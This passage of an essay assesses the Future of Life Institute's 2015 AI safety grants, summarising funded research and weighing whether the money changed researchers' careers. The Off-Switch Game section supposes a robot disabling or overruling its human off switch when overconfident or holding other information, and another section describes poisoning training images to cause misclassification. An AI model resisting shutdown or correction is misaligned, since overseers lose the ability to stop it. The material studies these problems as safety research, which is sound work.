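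Someone could find out by deleting the example and training the model again, but doing this for thousands of examples would take far too long. Koh and Liang instead calculate what happens if the example counts for very slightly more. The formula for its influence on the error in a test case is

−g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g(test) is the direction of change in the model's settings that increases the error on the test case fastest, and g(example) is the same for the training example. H measures how strongly the rest of the training data hold the settings in place. An example has a large influence if the model fits it badly, if it pulls the settings in a direction that matters for the test case, and if few other examples resist the pull. Deleting an example is roughly the same as reducing its weight by one share.

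The formula is exact only for tiny changes in simple models. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, its predictions closely matched the results when Koh and Liang deleted examples and retrained. On a small neural network, where the mathematical assumptions fail, the correlation between predicted and actual results was still 0.86.

They then created a fault on purpose and tried to find it. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 children who had not returned. That left four children, three of whom had returned, and the model then misjudged many children. Looking at its settings didn't reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had more weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. The influence scores made the cause clear, because each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential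 patient.

The same calculation also helps an attacker. Koh and Liang made invisible changes to training photographs of dogs and fish to try to make a model misclassify 591 test images that it had classified correctly. Changing one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, and changing ten was enough for all but one. When they explained the danger, they cited the 2011 overview that Rubinstein had helped write.

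Other researchers have extended the method. For example, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies it to language models. A positive score for a training example means the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example.

FLI's link to this paper is weaker than its link to the paper Liang wrote with Steinhardt. This one came out in March 2017, too late for the 2016 list, and Liang's proposal doesn't describe tracing predictions back to their sources. Influence functions date from the statistics of the 1970s and had hardly been used in machine learning. If the grant did pay for the work, it supported a line of research that Liang had not planned when he applied.

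Liang may also have made the move because of his co-author Jacob Steinhardt, who came from the AI-risk community and might have brought the subject to him even without the grant. In June 2016, Liang, Steinhardt, Thomas Dietterich and two MIRI researchers were among the organisers of a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's largest conferences.

### Dietterich: unknown unknowns

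Dietterich gave the clearest account of how he expected the grant to change his work. In the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement, he divided the history of AI into three periods. Early programs played chess and stacked blocks in worlds where they knew everything. From the 1980s, programs handled "known unknowns" by assigning probabilities to the possibilities. He said the FLI grant "will launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", the things a system's designers never thought of.

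His starting point was conformal prediction, an existing technique that produces a set of plausible answers instead of one. Suppose a program has 99 labelled animals and is given a new one. For each possible label, it scores how odd the new animal would look with that label and counts how many of the 99 look at least as odd with their own labels. If four or fewer do, it rejects the label. As long as the new animals come from the same source as the old ones, the program rejects the true label no more than 5% of the time. If it rejects every label, the animal is probably unlike the 99.

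That guarantee fails in the situation Dietterich cared about, when the world has changed and the new animal belongs to no known species. He proposed basing the oddness scores on anomaly detection algorithms, which look for cases unlike any seen before. For machines that act, he proposed first ruling out unsafe outcomes, then choosing the best of what remains. He also wanted systems to track as many variables as possible, because a system can detect a side effect only in the variables it tracks.

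The one paper that FLI credits to the grant is narrower. In it, Md Amran Siddiqui, Alan Fern, Dietterich and Shubhomoy Das studied how many ordinary examples a detector needs before it can reliably pick out rare patterns. Dietterich's group had already published test problems for anomaly detectors in 2013 and worked on spotting insider threats, so the paper, taken alone, looks like a continuation of that work.

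On balance, Dietterich's proposal and public activity favour "extension". Anomaly detection usually ends with an alert for a human analyst, but he now wanted a machine to use the alert in deciding what to do. In February 2016 he also gave his AAAI presidential address on robust AI, to an audience most of whom had not applied for FLI's money. But he had called for cautious machines in January 2015, before he applied, so the grant didn't give him the idea.

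### Russell: a game in which only the human knows the goal

In the late 1990s Russell proposed that machines could work out people's goals by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. He and Andrew Ng turned it into working algorithms in 2000. In his FLI proposal, Russell promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of the method, which his team delivered less than a year after the grant began.

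The first paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), notes that the original inverse reinforcement learning method assumes the person being watched is doing the job as efficiently as possible. People who want a machine to learn behave differently. They slow down, explain, and point things out.

The paper replaces watching with a two-player game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a random state of the world and a random goal for the human. The human knows the goal, but the robot knows only the odds of each possible goal. In every round, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal. This gives the robot a reason to learn the goal and the human a reason to teach it, without anyone programming in either behavior.

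Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. An efficient human makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below a half, guesses 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.90. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot takes this to mean that the human has no strong preference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.10 more. In the best solution to the game, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

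The team also proved that solving the game is much easier than solving cooperative games in general, because the human's goal is the only hidden information. At each point, the robot's best action depends only on the state of the world and the probability it assigns to each possible goal.

They tested teaching against efficient demonstration in a simulated grid world with 500 randomly chosen goals. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited all the valuable spots. Robots learned more from the teacher on every measure. A program played the human, and the robot learned with an algorithm that Ziebart had co-written in 2008. Ziebart therefore already had a tool useful for value learning, but asked FLI to fund something else.

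### Why an unsure robot leaves its off switch alone

The second paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), applied the game to a fear that Russell had been describing in public for years. It examined when a robot would have a reason to let a person turn it off. In the paper's game, a robot considering an action can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

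As a made-up example, suppose the robot calculates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is best because the human knows which case is real and will press the switch only in the bad one. The robot defers because the human's decision carries information it lacks, so it needs no special rule in favour of obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

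The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the example, suppose the human presses the wrong button some fixed fraction of the time. Waiting still beats acting as long as that fraction is below 40%, the chance that the action is bad. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, the human would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely sure has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. (The paper uses a more realistic human, who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same.)

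A robot is sometimes right to overrule a human. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult the same way. Designers can't fix this by making robots as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless to them. In simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as unsure as its evidence justified, and the loss in usefulness from making it more deferential than that grew with its number of options.

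"The Off-Switch Game" also points out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot had other sources, it might do best to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

Critics have attacked the assumptions more than the mathematics. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that the cooperative game replaces one hard problem, writing down the right goal, with another, assigning sensible odds to every possible goal. If designers give the true goal no chance, the robot will never learn it, however long it watches.

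Others have built on the work. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a faster way to solve the games, tested on a human and a robot cooking together. The robot infers what the human wants from both the ingredient she picked up and the one she didn't. If she had wanted soup, for example, she would have picked up the tomatoes. The paper still describes the real-world problem as far from solved. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a message about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what they want. The main result still holds. With a human who reasons imperfectly, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

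Both of Russell's papers acknowledge FLI among several funders. The first also lists two US defence research programs, Berkeley Deep Drive, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (which Russell led) and a National Science Foundation fellowship. The second omits the defence programs and adds Open Philanthropy and a National Science Foundation career award. The papers are clearly about controlling AI, so they aren't relabelled work, although their method clearly comes from Russell's earlier research. The grant didn't recruit him to the topic either, since he had been arguing for value learning before he applied.

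### Conitzer, Veloso, Weld and Li

Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, is the best candidate for someone who changed subject. He was known for computational work on game theory and voting, such as designing auctions that people can't manipulate. He and colleagues in philosophy and psychology proposed to FLI that they build a system that makes moral judgements.

Game theory usually judges an action by its results. Conitzer's team wanted to include other things people care about, such as rights, promises, family roles and motives. Suppose one person lends another money to invest, and the investment pays off. A purely self-interested borrower would keep everything, which most people would call a betrayal because of the earlier loan. To capture such judgements, the team's first paper suggested either extending game theory so that the history of a relationship matters, or collecting people's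 verdicts on many cases and training a program to predict them.

FLI's program page describes the second approach as work the team was developing with FLI's support, which ties it to the grant more closely than a place on the list does. Conitzer used methods from his earlier work, but moral judgement appears to have been a new subject for him. This conclusion is only fairly firm because the paper sets out a plan and reports no finished system, and it was written for a conference track that invites speculative ideas.

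Manuela Veloso's project also took existing work in a new direction. Her robots had been escorting visitors around Carnegie Mellon's buildings for years, asking people for help with tasks they couldn't do, such as pressing lift buttons. FLI paid her to make the robots explain what they had done. Stephanie Rosenthal, Sai Selvaraj and Veloso wrote a program that turns a robot's record of its route into sentences. Users can choose how technical and detailed the sentences are, and which part of the route they cover. A second paper, with Vittorio Perera, describes a way for people to refine the explanation as they go.

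The explanations cover where a robot went, which is much easier to explain than why a complex system made a decision. But Veloso wrote in her summary that people should be able to question robots and then correct them, which is a modest problem of control.

Daniel Weld's proposal closely continues his 1994 paper on safe software agents. He wanted planning programs that could tell good side effects from bad ones and would not knowingly break social norms. Between the paper and the proposal, he worked mostly on other topics, such as extracting facts from web pages and organising online volunteers. FLI may have given him a reason to return to the subject. But FLI's list includes no paper from his grant by the end of 2016, only a newspaper-style article on the threat from AI, so there is little evidence to judge by.

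There is even less evidence for Fuxin Li, of Oregon State University, whose earlier research was on recognising objects in pictures. He proposed that deep networks report how confident they were, based on how much a new image differed from the images they were trained on. A robot could then avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when its vision was unreliable. The idea is close to Dietterich's and Liang's. In 2017 he and Xin Li published a way to detect images altered to fool a network, which fits the proposal, but FLI's list ends too early to confirm a connection.

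### Work that made AI more capable

FLI had ruled out research whose purpose was to make AI more capable, and half of Li's project came close to that. Besides confidence estimates, he proposed to make the training of deep networks more automatic, with less manual tuning and fewer failures. Easier training makes networks cheaper and better for any use. The reviewers funded the project even though Li was open about this.

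Andre Platzer, who isn't among the ten, was just as open, writing that he proposed to advance KeYmaera, his existing tool for proving that cars and aircraft behave safely. Neither man deceptively relabelled his work, since the panel could see what it was funding. Under FLI's rule against "repackaging", reviewers could still decide that some existing programs were worth continuing.

Even Russell's grant produced a paper that has little to do with safety. Aijun Bai and Russell found a way for a planning program to group similar situations, so that it can look further ahead in the same time. FLI listed the paper among its AI safety publications for 2016 and described it as giving artificial agents "further foresight".

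## How much of the work would have happened without the grants?

Open Philanthropy judged that nine of the 37 projects probably depended on FLI's program, and that eight others had a fair chance of going ahead in some form without it. It gave no clear answer for most of the rest, and nobody else seems to have published an estimate. Economists who study grants in other fields have found that it takes a lot of money to move established scientists to new subjects, and FLI's grants were small.

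### Why good selection can look like a good grant

Vincent Conitzer's papers show that he took up a new subject after his grant, but they don't show that FLI's money was the reason. A review panel looks for people who are able and eager to work on its subject, and those people are the most likely to work on it without a grant. The better the panel is at finding them, the more impressive its winners' later work will look, whether or not the money helped.

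Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of FLI's 300 applicants would have done safety research regardless, that the panel gave them 30 of its 37 grants, and that the money changed nobody's plans. Three years later, 30 of the 37 winners (81%) would have published safety research, compared with 30 of the 263 rejected applicants (11%). The program would look very successful even though it had no effect on who did safety research.

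The grant winners may have been people who were already inclined to do this work, which economists call a selection effect. The effect of the money is the difference between what the winners did and what they would have done without it, and nobody can directly observe what they would have done.

Whether the money changed anything is a separate question from whether the panel favoured people who already held certain views. Katja Grace was committed to studying AI's future before she applied, but FLI's $49,310 helped AI Impacts pay a part-time researcher. Stefano Ermon had not published any concerns about AI, but he would almost certainly have written the papers FLI credited to his grant without it.

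### Open Philanthropy's count

In August 2015, before any project had received money, Open Philanthropy wrote that some winners would fairly likely have found funding elsewhere, but that it was "far from clear that the majority would have". It was not very worried about this because it wanted the competition as a whole to succeed, partly so that talented applicants would not be too demoralised to work on AI safety later.

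A year and a half into the projects, it sorted many of them into groups without naming most of them.

| Open Philanthropy's description | Projects | Would the work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No estimate |
| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
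| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| CFAR and its summer program | 2 | No estimate |
| Not described | 8 | No estimate |
| **All** | **37** | |

The five groups cover 29 projects only if none of them overlap. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether they do, so it may have left out more than eight projects.

If its tentative judgments were right, between nine and 28 projects needed the program. The lower figure counts only the projects it called unlikely to have happened otherwise. The higher figure adds every project without an estimate and all but one of the policy projects. That is 24% to 76% of the grants, too wide a range to conclude much from.

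The range is even wider in dollars. Nick Bostrom's centre, which received 22% of the money, could be grouped with either the policy projects or the effective altruism ones. Open Philanthropy thought some work in both groups would have happened anyway, but it did not discuss the centre by name.

Even some of the nine might have gone ahead later with money from Open Philanthropy. But it had read the proposals only because FLI held a competition, so it would first have had to hear of them some other way. Open Philanthropy later made its own grants to CFAR and the summer program, so at least those two could attract money from elsewhere.

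### The eight projects below the bar

About eight of the 37 grants were "below the bar" when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, meaning Musk's money would have run out before reaching them. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

This is good evidence that the panel had not run out of worthwhile proposals. It's weaker evidence that the money mattered, because a project that would have happened anyway can also go fairly well. Open Philanthropy gave no comparable figure for the 29 stronger proposals, so we can't tell whether six out of eight is better or worse than usual.

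In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the program would have funded the eight winners it took credit for without its money, but in its later review it considered it plausible that FLI would still have funded some of them by cutting other people's grants. It also took credit for the four winners Dario Amodei had helped through the first cut. It did not say whether any of those four were among the eight, so it was claiming credit for between eight and twelve grants.

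Open Philanthropy had an obvious reason to review its own grant kindly. Daniel Dewey, whose judgements make up much of the review, had also helped run the competition, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Even so, Open Philanthropy conceded that its contribution had probably made only a small difference to the papers and workshops FLI was counting, and Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, was not confident that it had been worth his time.

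The bigger weakness is that its staff had not evaluated the projects in depth and said they had low confidence in their judgements of them. They probably knew most about the effective altruism projects, because they had friends in that community and could guess what those friends would have done without a grant. They had much less basis for guessing what a professor at Duke or Oregon State would have done.

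### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Better evidence on how professors respond to money comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also invites proposals on particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

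He measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied. Both similarity and money affected who applied, but similarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of his results, the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was roughly 100 times as large as the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

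In an earlier version of the paper, Myers estimated that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which he called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures, from the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), imply a usual level of about $330,000 a year. His model also allowed for competition, since a bigger prize attracts more rivals. Scientists treated one more competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000, according to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

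FLI offered many of its winners about $60,000 a year and told finalists that asking for less would improve their chances. These amounts can't be compared directly with NIH's, because a medical laboratory costs far more to run than a computer scientist's office. The relative amounts are more troubling, since NIH paid extra to draw people towards its chosen topics, while FLI usually paid less than a researcher would expect from a federal grant, even after accounting for FLI's low overhead. If computer scientists respond like medical researchers, FLI should have attracted people who were already close to its subject, and their work should have shifted only a little. Six of the ten computer scientists whose work can be compared before and after the grants roughly fit that pattern, and three hardly moved at all.

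This need not mean the money was wasted. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that pushing researchers away from familiar subjects could make their work less influential, and cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund the people already working on it.

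On that view, a panel that rewards existing interests is doing what it should. The advice is harder to follow when hardly anyone works on the topic, as in AI safety in 2015. Open Philanthropy saw its grant mainly as a way to grow the field, and funding the same few people again grows the field only if they train or persuade others.

### Applying may matter as much as winning

The closest parallel to FLI's competition is a set of 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018, on subjects such as cybersecurity and materials for energy. Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied these calls in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, using records of all 1,234 applications, including the rejected ones. The foundation funded 152 of them, or 12%, about the same success rate as FLI's.

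Mancuso and Broström wanted to know whose research moved towards the call. They used a program that sorted the words in scientists' titles and abstracts into 200 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and then scored how closely each paper matched the text of the call. They averaged the scores for each scientist from five years before the call to five years after it. They then matched applicants with Swedish scientists in the same fields who had not applied but had similar careers and earlier scores, and compared how much each group's research had changed.

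Applicants' research moved towards the call's topic by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants' did, and the figure for rejected applicants alone was 11.6%. Winners moved no further than rejected applicants (the estimated difference was −1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero). Extra papers on other topics do not explain this, because winners did not publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants.

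Mancuso and Broström concluded that the call for proposals, rather than the money, had changed people's research. Writing a proposal makes scientists read about a subject, form ideas and meet collaborators, and rejected applicants can often find money elsewhere. A grant then works much like a prize for people who were already well placed.

If that holds for FLI, its call for proposals could have had more effect than its grants, and on about eight times as many people. But the numbers would look the same if applicants had been moving towards the topic anyway. Mancuso and Broström thought this could explain only a small part of their result, because the calls they studied were narrow and few scientists would already have a suitable project under way. That argument is weaker for FLI, whose call was so broad that a researcher already planning work on reliable software or better probability estimates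 could easily fit it in.

Other researchers have found that grants do change what scientists study, at least in some programs. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) studied American clean energy grants. The winners' later papers moved closer to the topic of their grant than the papers of similar scientists did. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, an agency that deliberately looks for people new to clean energy, and smaller under the National Science Foundation's general calls. FLI welcomed newcomers, like ARPA-E, but issued a broad call, like the National Science Foundation.

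Two European studies compared targeted grants with ordinary ones. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British grant holders and found that people with targeted grants changed their interests more, though both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ran out. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, on grants in Norway and Switzerland, reports no clear evidence of a larger shift with targeted grants. Papers acknowledging a targeted grant did have a more distinctive subject, but the recipients' work as a whole had changed much less.

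The papers that recipients credit to a safety grant will naturally be about safety, so FLI's list of those papers can't by itself show whether a grant changed someone's research direction. Finding that out would require looking at everything else the recipient published too.

These studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. Grant winners can look very different from people who never applied, as they would have in Sweden, even if the money had no effect. Only Mancuso and Broström followed rejected applicants.

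### Can paying people put them off?

A grant could also do harm if people who used to care about a subject for its own sake start to treat it as paid work. Legal scholars call this "motivational crowding-out". Underhill's *Money That Costs Too Much* describes the worry that a financial reward for good behaviour may weaken motives such as professionalism or civic duty.

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017), partly funded by Seth Baum's FLI grant, distinguishes two ways of getting AI researchers to build beneficial systems. Extrinsic measures are rules and incentives that influence researchers whether or not they care about building such systems, while intrinsic measures try to make them care. Baum thought earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures, although researchers' own motives could determine whether those measures worked.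 He also noted that incentives can provoke a backlash, as when industry fought taxes on pollution.

FLI used the grants as an incentive, and it used the open letter and the Puerto Rico conference to try to change what researchers considered respectable. Baum's argument implies that the money would have had more effect on people the letter had already persuaded, so it would be a mistake to credit the grants alone with any change that followed.

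There's no sign that FLI's money crowded out anyone's existing motivation, and the idea doesn't fit a research grant very well, because a professor mostly spends a grant on students, staff and travel for a project of their own design. Paying every professor who expressed concern about AI would have been a much better test of the theory.

The program seems more likely to have done harm by rejecting applicants. FLI turned down about 260 people, and if Open Philanthropy was right to fear that this would demoralise them, some may have dropped a subject they would otherwise have pursued. In Sweden, rejected applicants moved towards the subject. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people FLI rejected moved towards AI safety or away from it.

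### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The obvious study would follow everyone who applied to FLI in 2015, including those it rejected. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), much research on grants is limited because funders have scores for every application but see results only for the ones they funded.

A sudden budget increase can help answer this question because it funds people who would normally have been rejected. The same paper describes how American stimulus money briefly loosened the cut-off at an NIH institute, which funded 165 projects that its ranking rule would have rejected, alongside 458 that had met the cut-off. FLI's eight projects below its own cut-off are a much smaller example, and the natural comparison is with the finalists ranked just beneath them, who got no grants.

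The different accounts of FLI's program predict different results.

| Claim | What the study would find | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The money recruited newcomers | Winners with no earlier safety work move towards it more than similar rejected finalists | Applicants' names, reviewers' scores, all their papers before and after |
| The panel rewarded existing views | Among equally qualified applicants, those with a record of concern win more often | Applicants' names, scores, public statements before March 2015 |
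| The money paid for work that would have happened anyway | Rejected finalists carry out their proposed projects about as often as winners do | The rejected proposals and what became of them |
| The call recruited people, whether or not they won | Winners and losers both move towards safety more than similar people who did not apply | All of the above, plus matched non-applicants |

A panel might favour people already worried about AI, and the same call for proposals might still lead a few professors who win nothing to take up the subject.

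The publications are public, but the applications and the panel's written reports are not. FLI has the applications. Open Philanthropy saw every proposal and the panel's reports, but said in 2015 that it could not share the rejected proposals. Either organisation could do the matching itself and publish only totals, which would protect the rejected applicants. Otherwise a researcher would have to rely on rejected applicants who come forward, as a member of the containment group did, and they may not be typical.

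Measuring the results would also take some care. Ayoubi, Barbosu and colleagues, in *Research Direction and Science Evaluation*, scored how well fellowship applicants' projects fitted their previous work and current scientific trends, to see whether either affected their chances. Somebody could do the same with FLI's proposals, but "safety" is harder to score than "cybersecurity". A paper on estimating probabilities can use the vocabulary of FLI's call without having much to do with its aims, so someone would have to read the papers.

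### Could 37 cases settle it?

Comparing winners with rejected applicants almost certainly can't measure the average effect of the money, because the groups are too small. If 30% of the roughly 38 rejected finalists went on to do substantial safety work, the rate among the 37 winners would have to be roughly 60% for a study to have the conventional 80% chance of telling the difference from luck. Including all 263 rejected applicants lowers that to a little over 50%, but most of them were rejected after a quick first reading and make a poorer comparison.

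Finer measures would not solve the problem. To detect a shift as small as the one among the Swedish applicants, about an eighth of a standard deviation, a study would need about 1,000 people in each group. If each person's work before and after the call were closely correlated, 400 in each group might be enough. FLI had 300 applicants in total. By the same rough arithmetic, Mancuso and Broström, with 152 winners, could easily have missed an effect of the money that size, so they were right to say that they had not disproved it.

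The thirteen recipients with no earlier sign of concern matter most for recruitment, but the group is so small that only a very large effect would be detectable.

Tracing the rejected projects is more promising, because it requires estimating one proportion instead of detecting a difference between two. If someone traced all 38 or so rejected finalists and found that half had done the work they proposed, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, a much narrower range than Open Philanthropy's 24% to 76%.

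Winners had stronger proposals on the whole, so they would probably have found other money more easily than the finalists who lost. The share of losing finalists who did their projects anyway would therefore be more likely to understate how much of the winners' work would have happened without the grants. The teams that withdrew between the rounds would also be worth tracing, since they had other funding and had passed the same first cut. If they went on to do safety research without FLI, that would be evidence about how much the established laboratories needed its money.

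## Did the recipients stay with safety research after the money ended?

FLI's last first-round grants ended in August 2018. The fourteen recipients who had neither signed the open letter early nor sat on the AAAI panel are the best test of whether the grants recruited researchers. Nine of them have since made safety research a main line of their work, three have returned to it occasionally, and two seem to have dropped it.

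Nine of the fourteen stayed with safety research, but four of them were doing much the same work before FLI existed. The program could have recruited the other five for good, though two of those had another way into the subject.

### What became of the fourteen

"Safety research" in the table means work intended to make AI systems reliable, controllable or good for the people they affect, a definition about as broad as FLI's 2015 call. A "main line" is a large part of someone's published work or job since 2016, and an "occasional" topic is one they have published on a few times.

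| Recipient | Work since 2016 | Safety research | Same field before the grant? | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro | Law and ethics of autonomous weapons | Main line | Yes | Firm |
| Conitzer | Machine morality, cooperation between AI systems | Main line | No | Firm |
| Herd | Models of the brain, then AI alignment from 2023 | Main line | No | Fairly firm |
| Kumar | Safety research at DeepMind | Main line | Partly | Firm |
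| Liang | Robustness and testing of AI models | Main line | No | Fairly firm |
| Ouyang | Instruction-following models at OpenAI | Main line | No | Firm up to 2022 |
| Platzer | Proofs that vehicles and learning systems behave safely | Main line | Yes | Firm |
| Rubinstein | Security and privacy of learning systems | Main line | Yes | Fairly firm |
| Ziebart | Prediction from unrepresentative data | Main line | Yes | Fairly firm |
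| Ermon | Generating images and text | Occasional | Partly | Firm |
| Li | Computer vision | Occasional | No | Fairly firm |
| Webb | Economics of technology | Occasional | No | Weak |
| Aiken | Programming tools for supercomputers | None found | No | Fairly firm |
| Steunebrink | Building general-purpose AI at a company he co-founded | None found | Partly | Weak |

If the definition of safety research covered only work on keeping control of very capable AI, the count would fall from nine to three (Herd, Kumar and Ouyang), or four with Conitzer.

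Asaro, Platzer, Rubinstein and Ziebart stayed in fields they had already chosen, so their persistence is weak evidence of FLI's influence. In 2018, for example, Platzer and Nathan Fulton extended Platzer's safety proofs from vehicles that follow fixed rules to programs that learn by trial and error. The proof uses a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to establish which actions are safe in each situation, and the program may experiment among those actions. If the world stops behaving as the model predicts, the proof no longer applies, but the program can try to steer back to conditions that the model describes. This is roughly what Platzer had promised FLI, and also a natural next step in his research.

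### Five possible recruits

Conitzer is still the strongest case. The grant led him to study moral judgement, a new subject for him, and he was still working on it nearly nine years later. In 2024 he published a book, *Moral AI*, with Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had worked with him on the FLI project. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a halt to the largest training runs, lists him among its signers as director of a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon and head of technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

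Liang moved further into the subject after the grant than during it. With Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt, he worked on images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers had been proposing defences that worked until someone found a better attack. The three instead calculated an upper limit on the damage any attack of a given size could do, including attacks not yet invented, and trained the network to lower that limit. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could push the error rate above 35%, which is a weak guarantee.

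By then other funders were paying for this kind of work at Stanford. Raghunathan was one of the first students in a fellowship that Open Philanthropy set up in 2018 to build a community of AI researchers thinking about how to improve the outcomes of AI progress. Liang later turned to testing language models, and in 2022 his centre released HELM, a public comparison of models on robustness, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy. As with their earlier paper, Steinhardt may have drawn Liang toward this work without FLI.

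In 2015 Long Ouyang wanted to build programming tools that would work out what users meant, not just what they typed. Seven years later he was the first author of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which tackled the same problem on a much larger scale. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to copy them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each request, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and the first model was trained to produce answers that the second scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

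Paul Christiano, another first-round recipient, was a co-author. OpenAI used a closely related method for ChatGPT, making the paper one of the most consequential by anyone FLI funded. Safety and capability are hard to separate in this work, since a model that does what people ask is both easier to control and easier to sell. FLI's grant had supported an interest that Ouyang later pursued at OpenAI. But he had developed that interest through the study of language, where researchers had long asked how listeners work out what a speaker means, so he might have done this work without FLI.

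Ramana Kumar went to DeepMind, where he worked on what its safety researchers call goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system learns the wrong goal, even though its designers rewarded the right one, because both goals called for the same behaviour during training. In new situations, the system competently pursues the wrong goal. Kumar is listed among the pause letter's prominent signers. It is doubtful that the grant recruited him to safety research, because he may have been working with MIRI before he applied.

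Seth Herd might have been recruited to safety research, but only after eight years. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 project summary, he wanted to study AI with a motivational system copied from the human brain. He used a simplified model to look for two kinds of drift. The system's motives could change as it learned, or its motives could stay the same while its concepts changed, so that it pursued different things in practice. Such a system might start out safe and become dangerous as it grew more intelligent.

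Herd wrote on LessWrong that he did brain research until the end of 2022 and then began working on alignment full time. The grant money had run out years before. It may have kept him thinking about the problem, but his switch came just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the Astera Institute, a private foundation, supported his new work.

### Ermon, Li and Webb

In 2018, FLI gave Stefano Ermon a second grant of $100,000 for a project on value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind Russell's project. This was much closer to FLI's central concern than his first project, which was on probability estimates. The first grant may not have drawn him in, though, because his interests were moving that way before FLI asked for new proposals. In 2016, he and Jonathan Ho had published a method by which a program learns to imitate an expert.

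Ermon then became famous for a method he developed with Yang Song that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It became one of the foundations of modern image generators, and he later co-founded a company that applies the idea to text. In 2023 he co-authored a paper on a simpler way to train language models on people's preferences, without the separate model that Ouyang's team had needed. So he still contributes to safety research, but it isn't his main subject. One of his doctoral students, Pratyusha Kalluri, later won a fellowship from Open Philanthropy too.

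Fuxin Li kept publishing methods for showing which parts of a picture a network relies on, though he published more on recognising and tracking objects. Michael Webb, an economist, had proposed to study a tax dilemma. If machines put most people out of work, the state must tax those who still earn to support the rest, but high taxes discourage the effort that produces new technology. In his best-known later paper on AI, he instead compared the wording of patents with job descriptions to estimate which workers AI would affect. He kept working on the economics of AI for a while, but that counts as safety research only under a generous definition.

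### Russell's centre and Bostrom's centre

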